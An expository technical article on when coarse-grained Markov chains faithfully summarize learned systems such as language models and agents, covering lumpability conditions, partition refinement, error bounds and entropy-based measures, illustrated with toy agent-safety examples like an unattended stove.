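# When coarse-grained Markov models faithfully summarize the behavior of learned systems

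## What does it mean to summarize a learned system with a Markov chain?

A coarse-grained Markov model describes how a complicated system behaves over time by sorting its many possible states into a few groups and giving, for each pair of groups, the probability that a system now in one will next be in the other. Chemists have used such models for more than two decades to study how proteins fold and how drugs bind to them. Researchers now also fit them to learned systems, whose behavior comes from training. The system might be a robot controller trained by reinforcement learning, a language model, or an agent that uses a language model to carry out tasks, in each case together with its environment. These systems produce runs that are too long and varied for anyone to read through, but a person can inspect a table of probabilities with four rows, or forty, and use it to compute the chance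 of an accident. The result may be wrong, and if the states are grouped badly, it can stay wrong no matter how much data is used to estimate the probabilities.

### Markov chains and the questions they answer

A trajectory is the sequence of states that a system passes through in one run. The system has the Markov property if, once its present state is known, the earlier states in the trajectory don't help predict the next one. A Markov chain is a process with this property that moves in steps among separate states. Its transition matrix has a row and a column for every state, and the entry p(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j in one step, so each row adds up to one. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (Chakraborty, 2026) shows that the matrix and the starting probabilities together determine everything else about the chain. For example, multiplying the starting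 probabilities by the matrix n times gives the probabilities after n steps.

People use Markov chains to answer questions about long-run behavior and about particular events. A stationary distribution gives each state a probability that stays the same after another step. If the chain can get from any state to any other, this is also the share of time it spends in that state in the long run. An absorbing state is one that the chain never leaves, such as a crash. The first-passage time is the number of steps until a trajectory first enters a given set of states. The committor is the probability of reaching one set of states before another, for example harm before the task is complete. The term comes from chemistry, where *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (Weare and Dinner, 2026) defines it as the probability that a molecule reaches the product state before the reactant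 state.

Both quantities come from the same trick, which is to look one step ahead. The committor q(i) from state i is the average of the committors of the states that might come next, weighted by their probabilities:

q(i) = Σ p(i, j) q(j), with q = 1 in the set that counts as a hit and q = 0 in the other.

The mean first-passage time T(i) satisfies the same equation with a one added for the step just taken, T(i) = 1 + Σ p(i, j) T(j), and T = 0 in the target. A chain with m states gives at most m such equations, which a computer can solve quickly if m is not too large.

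### From a policy to a chain

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with choices in it. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action, often with a reward attached. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the children's game Orchard as an example. The players throw a die and try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. When the die shows a basket, they may pick from any tree. A policy is a rule for making such choices. Once the policy is fixed, for example as "always pick from the fullest tree", what happens next depends only on the die, so the game is a Markov chain, and the probability of winning under that policy is a committor. If the policy chooses actions at random,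 the chain's transition probabilities are averages over the actions, P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. Freezing a trained policy likewise turns any Markov decision process into a Markov chain, provided the policy depends only on the present state. A policy with a memory also gives a chain if the state includes the memory.

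### Why the detailed system is usually Markov

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution that it computes from its context window, the bounded stretch of text that it can take as input. Whether this process is Markov depends on what counts as the state. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) presents it as a standard example of a non-Markov process, because each token depends on the whole history, while *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that every such model is equivalent to a Markov chain. The latest token alone is not enough to serve as the state, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but the text in the whole window is. That text determines the distribution of the next token. The token drawn then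 determines the next context, because it is added to the end and, if the window is full, the oldest token is dropped. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives this argument for simpler models that look back a fixed number of tokens.

One can write out the full chain for a very small model. Zekri and colleagues trained a network with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three, which allows 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 contexts, and obtained all 14 rows of the transition matrix by giving the network each context in turn. The chain took about 300 steps to settle into its stationary distribution at the usual sampling temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the draws are) and about 30 steps at temperature 2. At 0.2 it had not settled after a million steps. Writing out the chain is infeasible for a model of practical size, because the number of contexts grows like the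 vocabulary size raised to the power of the window length. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues estimated that the matrix has about 10^9632 non-zero entries, whereas the training text had about 5 × 10^11 tokens.

An agent needs a larger state still. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models for agent work, defines the state as the contents of the context window, which include the task, the earlier conversation and the output of tools. But the software around a model often decides what goes into the window. *Position* (2026), a paper on the computing power of transformers, describes a context manager that stores text outside the window and uses it to assemble each new context. Two runs with identical windows can then diverge because their stored text differs. The environment also has a state, which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) formally describes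 as changing partly at random as the agent acts. So the fine state of an agent, the full description that makes the past unnecessary, has to cover the window, the stored memory and the files, websites or rooms that the agent works on.

Whether a system is Markov is mostly a matter of how one defines its state. Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman (2026) observe in *Markov state models revisited* that if a simulation depends on some stretch of its own history, one can enlarge the state to include that history. This is convincing for software that one could copy and restart, but less so when the environment contains people or live websites, whose full state nobody can record. There is also an implicit assumption that the transition probabilities stay the same over time. If a developer updates the model halfway through data collection, no single transition matrix describes both halves.

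### A worked example

Since nobody can write down the fine chain, people merge states. A partition is a rule that assigns each fine state to exactly one coarse state. The sequence of coarse states that the real system visits is the coarse process, and it need not be Markov even though the fine process is. Two fine states in the same group may have different futures, and the path by which the system arrived can be a clue to which of them it is in. (Lumpability is the condition under which such clues make no difference.)

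*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that monitors agents for approaching accidents, and it includes a household example small enough to work through by hand. An agent is cooking dinner when its user sends it to fetch a package, which could leave the stove unattended. The paper's safety rule lets the agent be away for up to ten minutes with the stove on. The version here drops the time limit and counts any exit with the stove on as a violation.

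The first step is to assign every fine state to one of four coarse states, based on whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. This labeling discards everything else, including the contents of the pot, the user's last message, and the text in the context window. "Stove on, agent out" is the hazard state, the one that counts as a safety violation. A run ends either in that state or safely, when the agent leaves with the stove off, so both of these states are absorbing. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) sets up its chains for agents in a similar way, with task success and fatal failure as the two end states.

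The table gives counts from 30 runs that all begin in the kitchen with the stove off. The 31 moves out of 184 are real data from Wang and colleagues, but the other counts are invented for illustration.

| From | Stove off, agent in | Stove on, agent in | Stove off, agent out (safe end) | Stove on, agent out (hazard) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove off, agent in | 129 | 31 | 24 | 0 | 184 |
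| Stove on, agent in | 25 | 69 | 0 | 6 | 100 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the fitted chain. An agent in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on at the next step with probability 31/184, or 16.85 percent, and an agent with the stove on walks out with probability 6 percent. The lag time is the interval between the two observations that make up a move, here one agent step. Counting pairs ten steps apart would give a different matrix. Wang and colleagues also add one to the count of every move that is possible in principle, so that possible moves missing from the data do not get probability zero. The example omits this adjustment.

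Now for the chance of ever reaching the hazard state. Write q(off) and q(on) for that chance from the two kitchen states. Looking one step ahead gives

q(off) = (129/184) q(off) + (31/184) q(on)

q(on) = 0.25 q(off) + 0.69 q(on) + 0.06

and the solution is q(off) = 0.20 and q(on) ≈ 0.35.

The 20 percent can be calculated without a Markov chain, because 6 of the 30 runs ended in the hazard state. The chain adds the 35 percent, the risk for a situation in the middle of a run, which a monitor could act on. A chain can also be built from fragments of runs. In one study that Weare and Dinner review, chemists ran simulations of five nanoseconds each, about 94 microseconds in all. From these they used a chain of this general type to estimate the rate at which two insulin molecules separate, a process that takes about 100 milliseconds. This makes the method appealing for estimating the probability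 of a rare accident without waiting for accidents. But this use also relies most on the Markov assumption, because there may be no complete run to compare the estimate with.

### Two kinds of error

The 6 percent in the table is estimated from six events. If the moves were independent draws, its standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points, and four times as many runs would halve it. This is estimation error, which comes from having too few trajectories and shrinks as we collect more.

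Now suppose that in 20 of the 100 moves with the stove on, the user had just called the agent away, and that five of the six exits were among those 20. The chance of walking out is then 25 percent after a call and a little over 1 percent otherwise, but the fitted chain uses 6 percent for both. A million more runs would make the 6 percent estimate more precise, but the chain would still use it in both cases. This is aggregation error, which remains even with unlimited data because fine states with different futures share a group. A statistical guarantee can easily cover the error from limited data without covering aggregation error. The guarantee in *ProbGuard* gives the number of runs needed to bring the computed probability close to the true one, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover an inadequate abstraction.

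A third question, whether the user has called, would fix this fault but double the number of coarse states. Ten yes-or-no questions give up to 1,024 states and about a million possible moves between them, and the same 30 runs would leave the counts for nearly all of those moves at zero. *Perspective* (2014), a review of Markov models of molecules, describes the same tradeoff, in which more states mean more statistical uncertainty when the amount of data is fixed. So reducing one error tends to increase the other, and the best partition depends on how much data there is.

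Whether a coarse chain is faithful also depends on the question it is used to answer. Aristoff and colleagues take a walker on eight positions in a row, who at each step moves left, moves right or stays put with equal probability, and merge the positions into four neighboring pairs. With unlimited data, the four-state chain correctly gives the long-run share of time in each pair as a quarter, but it underestimates travel time. Their matrices imply that the real walker needs 60 steps on average to get from the second position to the last pair, while the coarse chain, started in the first pair, needs 36. A walker who enters a pair from the left has to cross it before leaving on the right, but the coarse chain does not record which side the walker entered from. Similarly, the chain in the kitchen example matches the data on how many runs end badly but can still give the wrong time to step in.

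### Who has studied the problem

Lumpability theory, a part of probability theory, studies which partitions of a Markov chain's states produce a smaller process that is also exactly Markov. It usually assumes that the transition probabilities between the original states are known, so it deals with error from grouping states rather than from limited data.

The field with the longest practical experience of coarse-grained Markov models is molecular dynamics, the simulation of how the atoms in a molecule move. Its researchers call them Markov state models. Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026) collect the views of more than ten specialists after two decades of this work in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, and deliberately offer no consensus on how best to build these models.

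Researchers studying state abstraction in reinforcement learning ask which states a learner can merge and still find a good policy. Their work covers systems that choose their actions, as learned agents do, but they usually measure the error from merging by the reward lost, which a rare accident may barely affect.

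## When is the coarse process itself a Markov chain?

*Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states usually destroys the Markov property. In a 1960 textbook, John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell worked out when merging preserves it. Their condition involves only the fine chain's one-step probabilities, so checking it only requires adding up entries in each row of the transition matrix.

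### The Kemeny–Snell condition

Write p(x, B) for the total probability of moving from a fine state x into a coarse state B in one step, which is the sum of p(x, y) over all fine states y in B. A partition is strongly lumpable if merged states always have the same totals:

p(x, B) = p(x′, B) for every coarse state B, whenever x and x′ are in the same coarse state.

Two merged states may still have different transition probabilities to individual members of B, since only their total probabilities of moving into B have to match. By the theorem, the coarse process is a Markov chain with the same transition matrix for every starting distribution if and only if the partition is strongly lumpable.

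To prove the "if" part, suppose the condition holds and call the common total P(A, B). Take any history of coarse states that ends in A. We may be able to infer from it which member of A the system is probably in, so give each member x a probability c(x), with these adding up to one. The fine chain is Markov, so once we know x the history adds nothing, and the probability that the next coarse state is B is

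Σ c(x) p(x, B) = P(A, B) Σ c(x) = P(A, B).

The c(x) have dropped out, and they were the only place where the history came in.

For the "only if" part, suppose the coarse process is a Markov chain with the same transition matrix for every starting state of the system. If the system starts in a state x in A, it is in B after one step with probability p(x, B), so the matrix entry from A to B must equal p(x, B). If it starts in another state x′ in A, the same entry must equal p(x′, B). Hence p(x, B) = p(x′, B).

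The second half holds only if the coarse process has the same transition matrix for every start, a condition Chakraborty omits when stating the theorem. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the version without it. Two states are merged, and each leads in one step to one of two absorbing states, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 from the first merged state and 1/3 and 2/3 from the second. The system can be in the merged state only at the start, so there is no earlier history to affect the next step, and the coarse process is Markov for every start. But its first-step probabilities depend on which of the two states the system started in, so the partition isn't strongly lumpable.

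The condition also has a compact matrix form, which Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, use. Let P now be the fine transition matrix. Let Λ be a table with a row for each fine state and a column for each coarse state, with a 1 where the fine state belongs to the coarse state and a 0 elsewhere. Then PΛ lists all the totals p(x, B), and the partition is strongly lumpable exactly when some smaller matrix Π satisfies

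PΛ = ΛΠ.

The right-hand side copies each coarse state's row of Π to all of that state's members, so the equation means that merged states have identical rows in PΛ. Multiplying by P again gives P²Λ = PΛΠ = ΛΠ², and repeating this gives PⁿΛ = ΛΠⁿ for every n. So Π gives the right probability for each coarse state at every later step, from any starting point.

### Careful, sloppy and harm

In this example, each step an agent takes is either careful or sloppy. A careful step never leads to harm, and a sloppy step does with probability 0.1. After any harm, an operator restarts the agent, and its first step is careful. The other numbers are invented, and they make each kind of step tend to be followed by another of the same kind.

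| From | Careful | Sloppy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sloppy | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Harm | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we merge careful and sloppy into one coarse state called "working", the condition fails, because the total probability of moving to harm is 0 from careful and 0.1 from sloppy. We would have to merge them if the logs recorded accidents but not the quality of the work.

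The risk at the next step then depends on how long ago the last restart was. Just after a restart, the agent is always careful and the risk is zero. One step later, it is sloppy with probability 0.1, so the risk is 1 percent. After that, each step gives a careful agent another chance to turn sloppy, which raises the risk, but each step without harm is some evidence that the agent is still careful, which lowers the risk.

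| Steps since restart, without harm | Probability that the agent is sloppy | Risk of harm at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 18% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 32% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 43% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 49% | 4.9% |

The risk levels off at 5 percent. A chain fitted to unlimited data gives 4 percent for all of these rows, because the agent averages 25 working steps between a restart and the next harm. That estimate is too high for a freshly restarted agent and too low for one that has gone a long time without an accident, which is probably when an operator would feel safest.

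Lumpability is restored if the two harm probabilities are equal, for instance at 4 percent each. The agent could still switch between careful and sloppy at any rates, because the condition depends only on moves out of the merged state. But then there would be no safety reason to distinguish careful from sloppy.

If harm ended the run instead of leading to a restart, a working agent's coarse history could only be an unbroken string of working steps. The risks in the table would then depend only on the step number. The process would still be Markov, but its transition probabilities would change over time, so a fitted chain with one fixed matrix would be just as wrong.

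### When only some starting points work

Suppose the operator flips a coin at each restart to decide whether the agent begins with a careful or a sloppy step. If the two are equally likely now, they are still equally likely after a step without harm, since 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.10 + 0.85. So if a coin flip also decided the agent's first step, the risk of harm is 5 percent at every step, whatever the history. The coarse process is then a Markov chain, although the Kemeny–Snell condition still fails.

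A process is weakly lumpable if its coarse version is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution, though not necessarily for all. Suppose a coarse chain groups an agent's careful and sloppy steps into one state and gives a 5 percent risk at the next step. The true risk is zero if someone makes sure that the first step is careful and 10 percent if the first step is sloppy, but the chain gives 5 percent in both cases. So a weakly lumpable model of a learned system can fit its original data perfectly and still fail when users bring a different mix of tasks or an experimenter puts the system into a chosen state.

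In a more familiar example, Crane and colleagues consider card shuffling, with the order of the deck as the fine state and the top card as the coarse state. If each shuffle moves a randomly chosen card to the top, the next top card is equally likely to be any card, whatever the order was, so the partition is strongly lumpable. If each shuffle instead moves the top card to a random position, the next top card is often the one that was second, so its probabilities depend on the order of the rest of the deck. But if the deck starts in a uniformly random order, the top cards still form a Markov chain.

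Suppose a fine chain can get from any state to any other. If some starting distribution makes its coarse process a Markov chain (weak lumpability), then the stationary distribution does too, and every starting distribution that works gives the same coarse transition matrix. So if the coarse process still has memory in a very long run, no starting distribution will make it a Markov chain. The original agent, which always restarts carefully, is an example.

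The coin-flip agent also satisfies a stricter condition called exact lumpability, which concerns moves into states instead of moves out of them. For any two states in the same coarse state, the total probability of arriving from the members of any given coarse state must be the same. The equality of 0.95 and 0.95 above is one case of this, and the coin flip ensures the matching equality for moves out of harm. Under this condition, a system that starts evenly spread within each coarse state stays that way, so the coarse chain also gives the probabilities of the fine states. For example, we could say that a working agent is sloppy with probability one half without observing the quality of its work. Strong lumpability alone doesn't allow this, because it gives correct probabilities for the coarse states but doesn't determine how probability is divided within them.

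Weak lumpability does not require the merged states to be equally likely. Michel and Siegle construct a three-state chain in which the probabilities of two merged states stay in a ratio of one to three. The chain is weakly lumpable but neither strongly nor exactly lumpable.

### Remembering more than one step

If the present coarse state isn't enough to predict the next one, the last two may be enough. Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, call a partition strongly k-lumpable if the last k coarse states are always enough, with the same probabilities however the chain starts. One of their examples has four fine states, with 1 and 2 merged into A and 3 and 4 into B. State 1 never leads directly to B, while state 2 does so with probability 0.5, so knowing only that the system is in A isn't enough. If the system was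 also in A one step earlier, it is now in state 2 with probability 0.4, whichever member of A it came from, and so moves to B with probability 0.2. If it has just arrived from B, it is in state 2 with probability 0.2 and moves to B with probability 0.1. Earlier states don't change these probabilities.

We can therefore repair such a model by treating each pair of successive coarse states as one state, but this requires a larger table. With m coarse states and a memory of k steps, the table has up to m^k rows, so four coarse states with a memory of three steps need up to 64 rows instead of four.

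The repair doesn't work for the original agent, because no finite k makes this partition k-lumpable. If the last ten states were all "working", for example, the restart could have been nine steps ago or ninety, and the risk differs slightly between the two. The memory fades, though, and after 20 steps without harm the risk is within about 0.1 percentage points of its limit. A model that counts steps since the restart, up to 20, would be good enough for most purposes.

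### Finding the coarsest lumpable partition

There are always two lumpable partitions, as *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) points out. One puts every fine state in its own group and the other puts them all together. Neither is of much use, and some chains have no others. An algorithm called partition refinement finds the best one available. It begins with the distinctions that the user insists on, such as harm versus everything else, and splits groups only when it has to:

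1. For each fine state, add up its probabilities of moving into each current group.
2. If two states in the same group have different totals, put them in separate groups.
3. Repeat with the new groups until nothing splits.

A larger version of the agent uses two tools, A and B, and has a separate state for the careful step just after a restart.

| From | Restarted | Careful A | Careful B | Sloppy A | Sloppy B | Harm |
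|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Careful A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sloppy A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sloppy B | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm starts with two groups, harm and the other five states. The two sloppy states move to harm with probability 0.1 and the other three never do, so the five split into {restarted, careful A, careful B} and {sloppy A, sloppy B}. In the second round, the restarted state gets its own group because it moves to the sloppy group with probability 0.3, while careful A and careful B do so with probability 0.1. Nothing splits in the third round, because states in the same group now have the same total probability of moving to each group. Both careful states stay careful with probability 0.9 and turn sloppy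 with probability 0.1. Both sloppy states turn careful with probability 0.2, stay sloppy with probability 0.7 and move to harm with probability 0.1. The algorithm stops with four groups, which shows that the choice of tool makes no difference to the risk.

The second split shows how separating two states can require separating the states that lead to them. The restarted state carries no immediate risk of harm, but it leads more often to states that do. A larger chain can need many more rounds of splitting, each caused by the one before.

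The result is the coarsest lumpable partition that keeps the initial distinctions, because the algorithm separates two states only when every such partition must separate them. If two states share a group in a lumpable partition finer than the current one, they have equal total probabilities of moving into each of the finer groups. Each current group is a union of those finer groups, so the two states also have equal totals for the current groups, and the algorithm keeps them together. (In computer science, merging states that have the same labels and the same totals is a form of bisimulation.) *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018) describes a general version that handles a Markov chain with n states and m possible moves in time proportional to (m + n) log n, which matches the best known method.

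This is fast, but the algorithm needs a complete list of the fine states and exact probabilities. If we estimate the probabilities from counts, random error makes almost every pair of rows different, and the algorithm will usually separate states that belong together. Michel and Siegle describe a refinement procedure with a tolerance, which aims for partitions that are almost exactly lumpable. If no coarser partition meets the tolerance, the procedure puts each state in its own block.

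### Why exact lumpability is rare

For n fine states in m groups, the Kemeny–Snell condition amounts to (n − m)(m − 1) equations. In a group of size s, every state after the first (s − 1 of them) must match it in the total probability of moving into each of m − 1 groups, and the last total then matches because each row adds up to one. Three states in two groups give one equation, which the careful and sloppy states violate. Sorting the 14 contexts of the previous section's tiny language model into four groups would give 30 equations, though some would hold automatically because many moves between contexts are impossible. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, and there is no reason why this should make the remaining equations hold exactly.

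Geiger and Temmel cite a result by Gurvits and Ledoux that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense" among all chains, even if the coarse process is allowed higher-order memory. An arbitrarily small change to the transition probabilities can therefore make a lumpable chain non-lumpable, so a partition that is lumpable for one version of a model might lose that property after a little more training.

Symmetry is the usual reason for the exceptions. In the Ehrenfest urn, an example Chakraborty uses, N numbered balls lie in two urns and each step moves one randomly chosen ball to the other urn. If we keep only the number of balls in the first urn, we merge 2^N arrangements into N + 1 coarse states. For 100 balls, this reduces about 10^30 states to 101. The partition is strongly lumpable because all balls behave alike. With k balls in the first urn, the number falls by one with probability k/N, whichever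 balls they are. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) gives a smaller example from Kemeny and Snell, a weather model for the Land of Oz in which swapping rain and snow leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Merging them as "bad weather" gives a Markov chain in which good weather follows bad with probability 1/4. *The lumpability property for a family of Markov chains* (2013) shows that symmetry isn't necessary, because it proves that one family of chains has a lumping that no symmetry produces.

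Learned systems often lack the symmetries of their environments. A maze may have left-right mirror symmetry, but a policy trained in it can still turn left more reliably than right. The Markov chain for the policy and maze together is then asymmetric, so merging mirror-image positions introduces an error.

### Nearly lumpable partitions

If exact equality is too much to hope for, we can ask how far a partition is from it. A natural measure is the largest mismatch between the rows of merged states,

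ε = max ½ Σ |p(x, B) − p(x′, B)|,

where the sum runs over all coarse states B and the maximum is over all pairs x, x′ in the same coarse state. This is the largest difference that knowing the fine state could make to the probability of any event at the next coarse step. It is zero exactly when the partition is strongly lumpable, and for the merged careful and sloppy states it is 0.1. (Measures based on entropy average over states instead of taking the worst case.)

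Suppose each row of the coarse matrix is an average of its members' rows, so that every member's row is within ε of it. Then after k steps, the coarse chain's error in the probability of any coarse event is at most kε, because each step adds at most ε and doesn't magnify earlier error. Michel and Siegle prove a related bound that also grows linearly, but for the probabilities of the fine states, which they estimate by dividing each coarse state's probability among its members in fixed proportions. Their bound can therefore be positive even when the partition is strongly lumpable and the coarse probabilities are exact.

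*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) uses such a bound to analyze how to trace a wrong final result, such as the outcome of an AI's chain of reasoning, back to the step that caused it. The analysis compares two versions of a process that differ at one step. If each later step departs from the lumpable ideal by at most 0.001, then over 50 steps the error is at most 2 × 50 × 0.001 = 0.1, with the factor of two because both versions contribute. Emadi calls this kind of penalty "typically negligible". That may be fair for the probability that an answer is right, which is somewhere in the middle of the range, but it isn't fair for the probability of a rare accident. For a single process the same figures allow an error of 0.05, so if the true chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, estimates of zero and 5 percent are both within the bound. For safety, ε times the number of steps has to be small compared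 with the probability of harm, which is a much stricter requirement than being small compared with one. The agent with merged careful and sloppy states is far from meeting it, since its bound reaches 1 after ten steps and from then on allows any estimate.

### Can lumpability always be arranged?

Emadi also argues that lumpability is "a modeling choice rather than a restrictive hypothesis". If a partition fails the condition, one can add more context to the coarse states until it holds, so lumpability "can always be arranged, at the cost of enlarging the abstract state space". This is true, because in the worst case each fine state gets its own group, which is always a lumpable partition, but the question is how many coarse states are needed.

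For the three-state agent, the only lumpable partition that keeps harm separate is the full chain, which is small enough to use directly. For a language model, the full chain is the astronomically large table that coarse-graining was supposed to avoid, and refining a partition until it is lumpable is not guaranteed to give a much smaller one. Emadi gives the example of a partition by meaning, in which "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" count as the same state. For this partition to be lumpable, the model would have to continue from both wordings with exactly the same probability for every possible next meaning. Language models compute their probabilities from the words themselves, so this will be approximately true at best, and the size of the error has to be measured. Emadi accepts that the condition may hold only approximately in practice, and advises refining the partition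 when the process is very deep or the abstraction is coarse.

In practice, we can split a coarse state only by differences we can observe. If careful and sloppy steps look the same in the logs, no amount of data will let us separate them. The remaining option is to expand the coarse state to include its own history. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, describe the most compact way to do this, which comes from computational mechanics. It groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions about the future. These groups, called causal states, form a Markov process by construction, so here too we can always obtain the Markov property.

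But there may be infinitely many causal states. In the agent that always restarts carefully, every additional step without harm changes the predicted risk a little, so each number of steps since the restart is a separate causal state. Adding a yes-or-no label for whether the present step is sloppy would also make the process Markov, with only three states in all. So it can be worth a lot of effort to find a label that separates fine states with different risks, for example by having someone review a sample of the agent's steps, before resorting to a longer history.

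## How much information does coarse-graining lose?

Coarse-graining can lose two kinds of information. First, merging states can make it impossible to tell from the coarse path which fine path the system took. Second, fitting a Markov chain to the merged states can discard information that the coarse path still contains, because the chain predicts the next coarse state from the present one alone. Geiger and Temmel (2013) note in *Information-Preserving Markov Aggregation* that fitting a chain this way typically adds the second loss to the first. The first loss can be harmless even when it is large, but any loss of the second kind makes some forecasts worse than they need to be.

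### Entropy rates

The entropy of a random outcome, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures its uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an accident with a 4 percent chance of happening has 0.24 bits. The conditional entropy H(Z | W) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once we know W.

Let X₁, X₂, … be the fine states and Y₁, Y₂, … the coarse states, and suppose the system has run long enough that the probabilities of its states no longer change. The entropy rate is the uncertainty about the next state given the whole past:

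h(Y) = lim H(Yₙ | Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁) as n grows.

For the fine chain the present state is enough, so h(X) = H(X₂ | X₁). The first loss is the conditional entropy rate,

h(X | Y) = h(X) − h(Y),

which is the number of bits per step that we would have to add to the coarse path to reconstruct the fine one.

The second loss compares the coarse process with the fitted chain. At each step, take the true probability of the next coarse state given the whole coarse history, divide it by the fitted chain's probability, and take the logarithm. The long-run average of this is the Kullback–Leibler rate, D. With unlimited data the fitted chain has the true one-step probabilities of the coarse process, and the average works out to

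D = H(Y₂ | Y₁) − h(Y).

*A Generalized Framework for Kullback-Leibler Markov Aggregation* (Amjad, Blöchl and Geiger, 2017) states this formula and adds that no other first-order chain on the same coarse states has a smaller D. D is zero exactly when the coarse process is Markov. *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (Geiger, Petrov and colleagues, 2013) defines aggregation error as D and interprets it as the bits per step needed to correct the model.

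### A cycle with no randomness

Suppose a system repeats the cycle 1→2→3→1 forever, and we merge states 1 and 2 into A and call state 3 B. The coarse path is A, A, B, A, A, B and so on. An A that follows a B is state 1 and an A that follows an A is state 2, so we can recover the fine path from the coarse one, and h(X | Y) = 0.

The fitted chain is still a poor model. Half of all moves from A lead to A and half lead to B, so the chain gives each a probability of 1/2. The system spends two thirds of its time in A, so the fitted chain's entropy rate is 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.67 bits per step. The true rate is 0, so D is also 0.67 bits. Once we know where the cycle starts, the next 30 steps are certain, but the fitted chain gives them a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

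The fitted chain gives the correct average stay in A, two steps. But every real stay lasts exactly two steps, while in the chain half last one step, a quarter last two, and a quarter last three or more. One in 16 lasts at least five, so if five steps in A caused a failure, the chain would predict failures that can never happen. A chain that conditions on the last two coarse states would avoid these errors.

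### An irrelevant coin flip

If we add to the state of any Markov chain a fair coin that is tossed again at every step and affects nothing else, merging heads with tails loses 1 bit per step, which cannot be recovered from the coarse history. But the coarse process is exactly the original Markov chain, so D = 0. Agent logs contain a lot of information like this. For example, if software attaches a new random 128-bit identifier to every step, discarding it loses 128 bits per step without making any forecast worse.

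A partition can therefore be lossless without being Markov, or Markov without being lossless, and the other two combinations also occur.

| | Coarse process is Markov | Coarse process has memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fine path recoverable | Six-state chain (below) | Three-state cycle |
| Fine path lost | Irrelevant coin flip | Agent with careful and sloppy steps merged |

In the six-state chain from Geiger and Temmel's 2013 paper, each state leads to three states with equal probability. The coarse-graining sorts the six states into three groups so that every state leads to exactly one member of each group. The coarse path is a series of independent three-way draws, so it is Markov. Given the first fine state, the coarse path also determines the rest of the fine path, because the present fine state and the next group together identify the next fine state.

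### When can we recover the fine path?

The criterion that Geiger and Temmel proved in their earlier paper depends only on which moves are possible, not on their probabilities. It is whether two different fine paths can start in the same state, end in the same state, and pass through the same coarse states in between. If such a pair exists, the ambiguity keeps recurring, so the loss grows in proportion to the length of the path, and the number of fine paths that fit the coarse one grows exponentially. If no such pair exists, the total loss is at most 2 log₂(n − m + 1) bits however long the path is, where n is the number of fine states and m is the number of coarse states.

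The theorem covers chains that can get from any state to any other and have no fixed period. The three-state cycle has a period of three, but if state 3 sometimes repeats, the chain has no fixed period and the fine path is still recoverable.

If every state can lead to every other in one step, any merging loses information. More generally, if every state has at least *k* possible next states, a lossless partition needs at least *k* coarse states. This rules out small lossless summaries of language models. If a model could produce any of 50,000 tokens at each step, a lossless partition of its contexts would need at least 50,000 coarse states. Even much simpler text models allow little lossless merging. Geiger and Temmel fitted a chain to the letters and punctuation of *The Great Gatsby*, with 41 characters as states, and searched for lossless partitions that give a second-order chain. Only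 21 of the 820 possible pairs could be merged, and the smallest partitions had 37 groups.

A four-state or forty-state summary of a learned system will lose most of the information about the system's path through its fine-grained states. This is acceptable in itself, because a summary is meant to omit detail. For safety, the loss matters only if the missing information would have improved the forecasts.

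### What the fine state would add

To find out, we can compare how uncertain the next coarse state is when we know the present coarse state, the whole coarse history, or the present fine state:

H(Y₂ | X₁) ≤ h(Y) ≤ H(Y₂ | Y₁).

Geiger and Temmel's entropy test says that the two outer quantities are equal exactly when the partition is strongly lumpable. It needs only the long-run probabilities, although strong lumpability is a claim about every starting point. There is a version for longer memory, in which a partition is strongly k-lumpable exactly when

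H(Yₖ | Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁, X₀) = H(Yₖ | Y₀, …, Yₖ₋₁).

For the previous section's chain with four states and two-step memory, both sides are 0.733 bits. The fine chain's entropy rate is 1.480 bits, so the partition loses about half the information in the fine path but still gives an exact second-order model.

The previous section's agent, which always restarts carefully, fails the test. These are its values when we merge its careful and sloppy steps:

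| What we know | Uncertainty about the next coarse state (bits per step) |
|---|---|
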